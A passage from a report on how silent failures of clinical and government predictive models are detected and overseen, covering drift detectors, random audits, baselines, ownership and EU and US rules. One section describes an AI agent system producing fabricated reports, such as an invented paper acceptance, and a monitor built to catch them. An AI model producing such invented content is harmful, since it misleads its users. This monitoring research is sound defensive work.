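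Researchers tested the detector on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, by repeatedly comparing 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. The detector raised an alarm after the first wave began and again after it ended, with some delay each time. The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed.

The inputs had drifted, but this is not evidence that the model was failing. Kore and colleagues argue that such an alarm is still a useful prompt to retest the model. This is reasonable, because an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them, and because the software that extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports might itself have become less reliable. But the hospital didn't need a detector to learn of this change because, as Kore's team acknowledges, radiologists could plainly see both the unusual lungs and the drop in patients with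 other illnesses.

The researchers then created subtler changes by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The detector raised an alarm when they replaced 5% of the sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35, which raised that group's share from about 6% to 11%. For patients aged 65 or over, it raised an alarm only when they replaced 30%, which raised that group's share from about 62% to 73%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

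Detection also depended on the number of images. With 4,000 images, the detector responded to extra male patients only when they replaced 40% of the sample, and with 500 it did not respond even at 50%. The Mississauga hospitals, which produced about 131 usable images a day, would need a month to collect 4,000. A hospital that takes 20 a day would need more than six months.

If half the patients are men, replacing 40% of them with men raises the share to 70%. Hospitals record each patient's sex, so counting the same 4,000 records would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 53%. Analyzing the images is therefore a poor way to detect recorded changes and is more useful for unrecorded ones. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) gives the example of a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its developers test it at many sites, but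 in practice it may be used mostly at hospitals with poorer cameras. This shift is hard to detect because each image is of a familiar kind and only the mix has changed.

Some published tests are much easier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated changes such as a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's, or from chest X-rays to other kinds of X-ray. The monitor detected them, but radiology staff would notice such changes too.

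### Alarms about changes that do no harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested whether an alarm means that a model has become worse. They used two public models that read chest X-rays. Each converts an image into 1,024 internal numbers, then combines those numbers into its final outputs.

The model's last step ignores some changes in its internal numbers. For example, if the score is a + b, and a rises from 3 to 4 while b falls from 2 to 1, the score is still 5. A monitor that tracks a and b will detect a change even though the score is the same. The researchers altered the internal numbers in this way six times, leaving the outputs the same to more than 12 decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did.

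They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The output monitor raised an alarm in 52% of these tests. The internal monitor raised one in 97%, so its alarms can't help an engineer tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

Badea and colleagues mainly measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The best predictor of how much this score would worsen was how far the average predicted probability had moved. The internal monitors did no better than assuming that every change did average harm. When they measured harm as a loss of AUC instead, an internal monitor did best. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a monitor.

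These results come from artificially altered images, and neither model reached the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance for the main experiment. The researchers disclosed this and made no claim about clinical use. The results for the six harmless alterations are still convincing, because the outputs stayed the same by construction.

### Tests on hospital records

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. A detector compared the model's outputs over time.

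| Change in the data | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Younger patients | Yes |
| Patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute care | Yes |
| Model moved from community hospitals to academic ones | Yes |
| Model moved from academic hospitals to community ones | No |
| Fewer of two kinds of blood test at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive version of a heart test at two hospitals | No |
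| Different mix of men and women | No |
| The pandemic, taken as a whole | No |
| April 2020, using a 14-day window | Yes |

The last two rows show that the detector found the first wave of COVID-19 only when it compared short periods, because a change that lasts a few weeks is diluted in a sample covering several months.

Unlike Kore's team, Subasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell after some of the changes. When the hospital ordered fewer of the two blood tests, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Moving the model from community to academic hospitals reduced the AUC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over.

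The study also reports that retraining the model after each alarm raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it alone. This is hard to believe because the original model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. If the retrained model had reached 0.87, the old one must have fallen to 0.43, which is worse than chance. The study also found that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. That is more plausible, but it comes from a simulation on old records in which no clinician had to respond to an alarm.

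Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, measured how many patients a detector needs, using records from two hospitals in a public sepsis dataset. Their detector compares 34 measurements one at a time, produces a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm at 0.30. They set that threshold using the first hospital's patients, then tested the detector 100 times at each batch size on new patients from each hospital.

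| Patients in each batch | AUC of the drift score | Alarms for the other hospital | False alarms for the same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The AUC measures how well the score distinguishes the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the score separated them almost perfectly, but the detector never raised an alarm because its threshold was too high for batches of that size. The average score was 0.15 for the other hospital and close to 0 for the same hospital, so a lower threshold would have caught the difference.

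This was also an easy test, because every patient in the changed batches came from a different hospital, whereas in ordinary drift only some patients change. Afdideh and colleagues state that their detector covers only changes in the inputs, so it would miss a change like the one in the vaccine example.

### How much evidence comes from live systems

Few researchers have tested monitors on working systems. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources and found nine live evaluations. Of the 45 sources with no formal evaluation, 42 are not academic publications, and most of those are websites of companies or projects that offer monitoring tools.

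These websites often give usage figures instead. One company claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another claims to have monitored more than 10 billion predictions. Neither figure measures how many failures the software caught or missed. Companies carried out six of the nine live evaluations, but eight of the nine appear in academic publications.

The review also found only two studies in which practitioners tried a monitor under controlled conditions. Most evaluations measure speed, the accuracy of the monitored model or changes in the data, and few measure whether monitoring helped people make better decisions. Software usually detects the problem and sends the alert, but people still do most of the work of setting up the monitor and finding the cause, so a test that ends with the alert leaves out much of the process.

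### An automated reader for an agent system

People had found most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant, the agent system described earlier, by reading its messages. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate that reading with software called an observer, which looks for plausible but false content, such as an analysis of a crisis that never happened.

The observer works in two stages. Five fixed rules first search each message for signs of past failures, such as error codes in the text or the same filler sentence repeated three times. If a rule finds something, a language model evaluates the message and must support any failure it reports with an exact quotation. The observer discards quotations that don't appear in the message.

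Wu tested the rules on 14 messages. They caught all six known failures, raised no false alarms on four sound messages, and missed all four failures of a new kind, such as an invented report that a conference had accepted a paper. Wu wrote the rules from the known failures, so the rules were almost certain to catch them. With only four new failures tested, the true detection rate for that kind could be as high as about 50%.

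The language model is more flexible than the rules and might recognise an invented conference report, but it normally reads a message only after one of the rules has flagged something. This saves money, since a day with no alarms costs nothing, but it makes new failures harder to catch than they need to be.

Wu ran the observer in the background before letting it affect scores and alerts. On its first run it wrongly flagged star ratings as repeated filler, and Wu corrected the rule. The observer then ran for 26 days without an alarm. Wu had written the rules for analysing the live period in advance, including a promise not to present the absence of alarms as success. The observer again raised no alarm in the 12 days of live use that Wu could analyse.

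The observer raised no alarms in the live trial, so Wu rightly reports its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, as undefined rather than 100%. The 12-day trial was also too short to show much. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled, only three were fully within the observer's reach, and 16 left nothing for it to read, as when a program stopped without a message. If about three failures fully within its reach occur in eight weeks, fewer than one would be expected in 12 days.

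The observer also had ten silent failures. In one, the language model received only the first 2,000 characters of a message and reported that the message had been cut short. In another, the observer's tests wrote invented failures into its real records for about two months. On the first day of live use, reports wrongly stated that its findings affected the system's scores. Audits and people reading the output critically uncovered these faults, which the observer's ordinary operation had not revealed.

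As in the earlier study, Wu both ran the system and judged the results, so an independent test might find different rates. Wu concludes only that the observer can take over the search for known failures, which leaves people more time to look for new ones.

### Why spotting an error differs from spotting a decline

Someone who sees few cases can notice a single wrong answer much more easily than a rise in a model's error rate. Suppose a doctor sees ten predictions a month and recognises every error. If the model is right 90% of the time, she will see two or more errors in about 26% of months. If its accuracy falls to 80%, that rises to about 62% of months, so she can conclude little from one bad month. After the same drop, an analyst with 1,000 predictions would find about 200 errors instead of 100, far more than chance could explain.

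Most experiments on people concern single errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people supervise an automated system that watches for faults during a simulated flight. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed over time for others. When participants also had other tasks, they missed more of the system's failures if its reliability was constant. When supervising it was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

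The researchers called this effect complacency. It suggests that when a model drifts after working steadily for years, its users may be least alert just as it starts to fail, because they have had little reason to check it. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because it measured whether people caught individual failures, not whether they realised the system had become less reliable.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of this research, concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also describes automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the system gave no warning. This bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions don't prevent it. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the things that influence how well people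 monitor automation, along with its reliability and consistency. A nurse on a busy ward is more like the participants who had several tasks than like those who only had to watch.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model, one that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and explanations of the model's predictions did not repair the harm. The bias was there from the start, so the experiment did not involve drift, but it found that many clinicians could not avoid being misled in individual cases. Clinicians who accept a wrong prediction have no error to report, so a committee that relies on their reports may not learn about the most damaging failures.

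Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when the researchers also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the model. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. The experiment measured how well surgeons read single scans with help from a useful model, so it can't show whether highlighting would help them notice a bad one.

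*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) randomly divided 101 physicians into four groups. One group received no advice, and the others received a language model's advice as a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. This design can show which format leads to better diagnoses, but not whether physicians would notice that the model had become worse over time.

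To test that, researchers would need to give people a long series of cases, lower the model's accuracy partway through without telling them, and record how many cases passed before anyone reported a change. One group could see a running count of the model's errors, and another only the individual cases. If the arithmetic above is a good guide, the group with the count would notice much sooner, even if its members were no better at judging a single case.

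## What the pattern implies for the design of human oversight

Human oversight of a predictive model often means that a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. For example, a clinician examines the patient after an alert, or a council officer checks a claim that the model has scored as high-risk. These reviews can correct individual mistakes, but most of the documented failures became clear only when someone compared many predictions with actual outcomes. Oversight will catch silent failures reliably only if it includes such comparisons and someone is responsible for making them.

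### Reviewing each decision

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green argued that requiring a person to review decisions can make matters worse. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement.

Human oversight policies let an agency use a tool that would otherwise seem too risky, provided a person can overrule it. But people often accept wrong advice, and they also overrule correct advice, so this condition gives little protection. When the tool does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the decision. Green wants the agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public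 should then be able to review that case and reject it.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's premise. Owens and colleagues interviewed a legal expert who made a similar complaint about hospitals, comparing reliance on the physician to taking every player except the goalie off a soccer field.

Reviewing each alert also leaves out the cases without one, such as the two thirds of sepsis cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan.

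There is still a good case for keeping individual review. A reviewer can have information that the model lacks, such as that a patient has had the new pneumonia vaccine. Someone refused a benefit can explain their circumstances to a person who can change the decision. Green's argument is strongest against treating review as a reason to permit a tool, and an agency can keep its reviewers and still have to prove that the tool works.

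Human review can also produce evidence about the model's accuracy if the agency organises it well. If officials see the model's recommendations first and approve 98% of them, the model may be right 98% of the time, or the officials may approve almost everything regardless of whether it is right. If officials instead record their own judgement on a random sample of cases before seeing the recommendation, the rate at which they disagree with the model can help the agency distinguish between these explanations.

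### An outcome measure that the model can't influence

Official flu counts revealed the errors of Google Flu Trends, and a national register of heart operations revealed those of EuroSCORE. Both records were kept for other reasons and did not depend on the models. An operator needs a similar record of outcomes for its own model, with a written definition of the outcome that stays the same from year to year. Someone other than the model's developer should choose the definition, to avoid the problem with Epic's billing codes.

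Measuring outcomes costs money, and people often adopt a model because it replaces a slow or expensive count. But a sample may be enough to detect a failure. If only a tenth of the clinics that report flu-like illness to the CDC had kept reporting, they would still have seen about 60,000 patients a week. Chance alone would rarely move their figure by much more than 0.1 percentage points, although differences between clinics would add to this. Google's estimate at the peak of the 2012–13 season was 4.5 points above the CDC's.

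Even a perfect count is hard to interpret when doctors act on the predictions. A hospital can deal with this by introducing the model ward by ward, in random order, and comparing patients in wards with and without it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists one such trial, in which a digital early-warning score made no difference to deaths, length of stay or admissions to intensive care. Another trial, which randomly assigned groups rather than individual patients, reported 35.6% lower mortality with a different system.

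### A random audit of the cases the model did not flag

An operator can routinely do a smaller version of the Michigan sepsis study by reviewing a random sample of the cases its model did not flag.

Suppose a hospital expects 5% of the patients its model doesn't flag to turn out to have the disease, and calls this the miss rate. It wants to know whether the rate has risen to 7%, which would mean 180 more missed cases among 9,000 unflagged patients. If p₀ is the expected rate and p₁ the rate the hospital wants to be able to detect, the number of cases to review is

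$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the miss rate is still 5%. The test is two-sided, so it would also respond to a fall in the rate. The 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a true rate of 7%. The required sample is about 1,030 cases. Reviewers would expect to find 51 or 52 misses among them if the miss rate were 5% and 72 if it were 7%. The hospital would act if they found 66 or more.

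Smaller changes are much harder to detect, and a hospital that wants fewer false alarms has to review more cases.

| True miss rate, if the hospital expects 5% | Cases to review, 5% chance of a false alarm | Cases to review, 0.1% chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,930 | 8,410 |
| 7% | 1,030 | 2,170 |
| 8% | 480 | 990 |
| 10% | 185 | 375 |

The last column matters to an organisation with many models. If it ran 200 such tests a year at the 5% level and nothing had changed, it would expect ten false alarms, each of which staff would have to investigate. At the 0.1% level it would expect one every five years, but would need about twice as many reviews.

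At ten minutes a record, reviewing 1,030 cases takes about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time. Detecting a bad failure takes far less work. If Epic's model had caught 80% of the sepsis cases at Michigan with the same number of alerts, about 1.6% of the unflagged stays would have involved sepsis, instead of the actual 5.4%. A random review of fewer than 200 unflagged stays would probably have revealed the difference.

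An audit of patient records can't find a disease that nobody tested for, so some audited patients may need to be tested. The miss rate also rises when the disease becomes more common, even if the model ranks patients as well as before, so the audit detects a problem without identifying its cause.

A random sample also contains few members of small groups. If middle-aged Muslim women are 2% of a hospital's unflagged patients, a sample of 1,030 would include about 21 of them, and reviewers would expect to find one miss among them. The hospital would have to deliberately sample more of these women, which requires it to use data on religion.

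*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets operators process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not share the data with anyone else under this provision, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These safeguards protect patients, but they make it harder for an outsider to repeat the check or for the hospital to compare one year with another.

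To audit its model, a lender has to make some loans that the model would reject. In the earlier example, the model predicted that 30% of rejected applicants would default, when only 10% would have. Lending to 40 of them at random would probably show the error. If the model were right, though, about 12 of the 40 would default, which would harm them as well as the lender. Keeping the loans small would limit the damage.

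### A simple baseline that the model has to beat

Google could have tested its flu model every week using two-week-old CDC data as a baseline. For another model, the baseline might be last year's rate, a points score that a nurse can add up by hand, or the previous version of the model. Once an operator has outcome data, the comparison takes almost no extra work.

A baseline also helps an operator find the cause of a decline. Suppose a model's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.72. If the baseline's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.62 over the same period, the outcome has probably become harder to predict, or staff have started recording it differently. If the baseline's AUC stays at 0.70, the problem is more likely in the model or the data it receives.

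A rule that the model must always beat the baseline could remove a good model after one unlucky month. The operator can avoid this by deciding in advance to withdraw the model only after, say, three consecutive quarterly losses. If a sound model beats the baseline in 80% of quarters, and quarterly results are independent, the chance of it losing any particular three in a row is under 1%. But a model that suddenly becomes useless can then stay in use for nine months, so the operator also needs a quicker check for large drops in performance.

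A simple tool that beats the model may still be a poor replacement, because using a score as an alarm causes problems of its own. Amusa and colleagues describe alerts that two Duke University hospitals built on the National Early Warning Score, a points system based on vital signs. The hospitals recorded 175,357 alerts, about four per patient in the period after the launch. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the alerts had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

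COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, alerted each nurse 1.65 times a month, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of its alerts. The share of sepsis patients who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower after its introduction, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. An operator should therefore collect baseline data while the model runs without showing staff its alerts, and should decide how staff will work without the model before switching it off.

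### A named owner and an expiry date

More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model four years after the Michigan study, and nobody had to make a decision for that to happen. The specialists Owens and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should monitor models, and one advised putting together a broad team so that, if something went wrong, "you can all share the blame together". Sharing blame this way leaves no individual responsible for switching the model off.

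In a review of hospital AI in the United States, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in published studies. One evaluation of software that helps radiologists find blood clots in the lungs recorded 12 missed diagnoses, and it was unclear who was responsible for them. Naveed and colleagues also note that monitoring works only if the organisation has clearly assigned responsibility and can act on the results.

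Oversight of predictive models could follow the example of hospital laboratories. Another specialist told Owens and colleagues that US federal rules require a laboratory to validate a test locally even if someone has already validated it elsewhere. Each laboratory must appoint a director, who can delegate work but has to document the testing and oversight, and inspectors visit. A predictive model could also have a director, with the authority to switch it off without asking a committee first.

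Naming one person as a model's owner carries risks. An owner who chose the model has a reason to defend it, and one without staff or money can become a scapegoat, much as Green fears for front-line officials. The owner should be someone who neither bought nor built the model, and should have a budget for audits. The responsibility should be attached to a post rather than a particular person, because trained staff often leave.

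At present, a hospital that never checks a predictive model can go on using it. If approval expired after 12 months unless the model's owner produced fresh results, the hospital would have to stop using the model. This would also weaken any incentive to stay ignorant of the model's faults.

If a model expires unless someone renews it, a good model may lapse because the paperwork was late, and patients would lose a useful alert. A short grace period would reduce that risk. Expiry does little against sudden faults, such as one caused by a change in diagnosis codes the day after a renewal, so the model's owner also needs authority to suspend it between reviews.

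### Reports from users and the people judged

Claude's users and the nurses at Michigan had someone to tell when they noticed a problem. If several nurses each see a single odd result, they may never learn about the results the others saw.

A shared log could connect odd predictions that each nurse would otherwise take for a one-off. If 200 nurses each saw one every two years, the log would receive about eight reports a month. A rise to 20 the next month would probably not be chance. Publishing the counts, along with the number of predictions made, would also let other organisations with the same model look for the same problem. Such a warning could have helped any of the other customers for Epic's original model.

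Reports are a poor measure of a model's error rate, however. Like flu searches, they may rise after a news story even if the error rate hasn't changed. An operator that makes reporting easy will receive more reports than one that hides the form, and so look worse. Patients whose alert never sounds, and applicants who don't know that a model scored them, will not report anything. The operator should therefore tell people when it has used a model to judge them. It can then use the reports to decide which cases to audit, and use the audits to measure how often the model is wrong.

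### Access for outside researchers

Reporters could test Geolitica's crime predictions only because someone had left them on an unprotected server, and STAT's academic partners had to build stand-ins for two commercial sepsis models. Operators could make such tests possible by storing every prediction with its date and adding the outcome once it is known. The law could require them to give approved researchers access to these records, and could forbid contracts that stop the researchers from publishing the results.

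Researchers evaluated Epic's model without its code, which partly answers developers' reasonable objection that their models are trade secrets. A company might still fear that a rival with enough inputs and scores could train an imitation, so access agreements would have to restrict what researchers do with the data.

Patient privacy is a more serious concern, because health records can identify people even without their names. Researchers can sometimes avoid moving the records by sending the test to the hospital. Conteh and colleagues describe MedPerf, a project that tests models this way and involves more than 20 companies, 20 universities and nine hospitals in 13 countries. It still faced regulatory, legal and reputational barriers, so the method reduces the privacy problem but doesn't make access easy.

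Outside checks also come late, as the published evaluations of Epic's model did, so hospitals that relied on them alone could use a failing model for years. Faster publication would help, but the first warning should come from the operator's own audit. Outsiders are more useful for checking whether the operator did that audit honestly and defined the outcome sensibly.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

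The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including models used to assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

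The Act's rules on human oversight are broader than a requirement to review each decision. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, overrule it and stop it. They must also help overseers stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the experiments suggest that people who know about automation bias are still prone to it. The amendment has also weakened a related duty, so operators must now take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

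The rules on post-market monitoring come closer to addressing the documented failures. The developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. The European Union has dropped a compulsory template for these plans, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A developer could presumably satisfy the rule by monitoring inputs and scores, unless the guidance specifies data on independent outcomes.

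Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner when someone has died. The duty depends on a link, or a likely link, between the system and the harm. When a model fails silently, this link often goes unrecognized, since staff may attribute a death to the illness.

The transitional rules contain a larger gap. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A drifted model's design has typically stayed the same while the world changed, so the exemption covers many of the models most in need of checking. It may also discourage retraining if regulators come to treat retraining as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

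### US rules for hospital models

The US has no equivalent general law, and hospital models fall under several agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device before its release. Conteh and colleagues report that the FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, and they found that continuous surveillance after release was underused. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and the FDA publishes the reports. But the FDA does not review many of the prediction tools hospitals use.

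A second agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. An earlier ONC rule required developers to supply a "model card", a standard description of each predictive tool, and to manage the tool's risks.

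ONC published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes both requirements (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). It takes effect on 28 December, with some changes following on 1 January 2027. The rule also ends a duty to review the information every year (Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026).

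When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. This concern has some merit, because a card written by the developer would not have revealed the sepsis model's poor results at Michigan. But a card that explained how Epic defined sepsis could have warned hospitals that the model learned from billing codes. The old requirement was a weak check on silent failure, and the new rule does not replace it.

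The table compares the six measures with the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the US rules for hospital models.

| Measure | EU AI Act | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcome measure | Partly: developers must monitor performance, but the measure need not be independent | No general duty |
| Random audit of unflagged cases | No | No |
| Baseline the model must beat | No, though developers must declare the system's accuracy | No |
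| Named owner and expiry date | Partly: trained people with authority, and a way to stop the system | No |
| Error reports with published counts | Partly: serious incidents go to the authorities, with no duty to publish counts | Partly: published reports of serious harm, for medical devices only |
| Access for outside researchers | No | No |

In the EU, some AI systems need a certificate from an outside body, which expires after at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for the other listed uses. Among those other uses, however, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve an outside body. The developer of a credit-scoring model assesses the model itself, so there is no certificate to expire.

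Some public bodies will have better access than researchers. National agencies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the authority that supervises it. The EU's AI Office can order companies to keep data and can appoint independent experts, but only for certain systems, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. The Office's powers would not normally cover a hospital's sepsis model.

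American hospitals can still ask for more than the rules require. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, developers may have continuing duties under customer contracts and laws against discrimination. A contract could oblige the supplier to store every score, explain how it defined the outcome and allow publication of test results. Small hospitals may have trouble getting such terms, because 79% of the hospitals that use predictive models get them from their health-records supplier, and changing that supplier is expensive.
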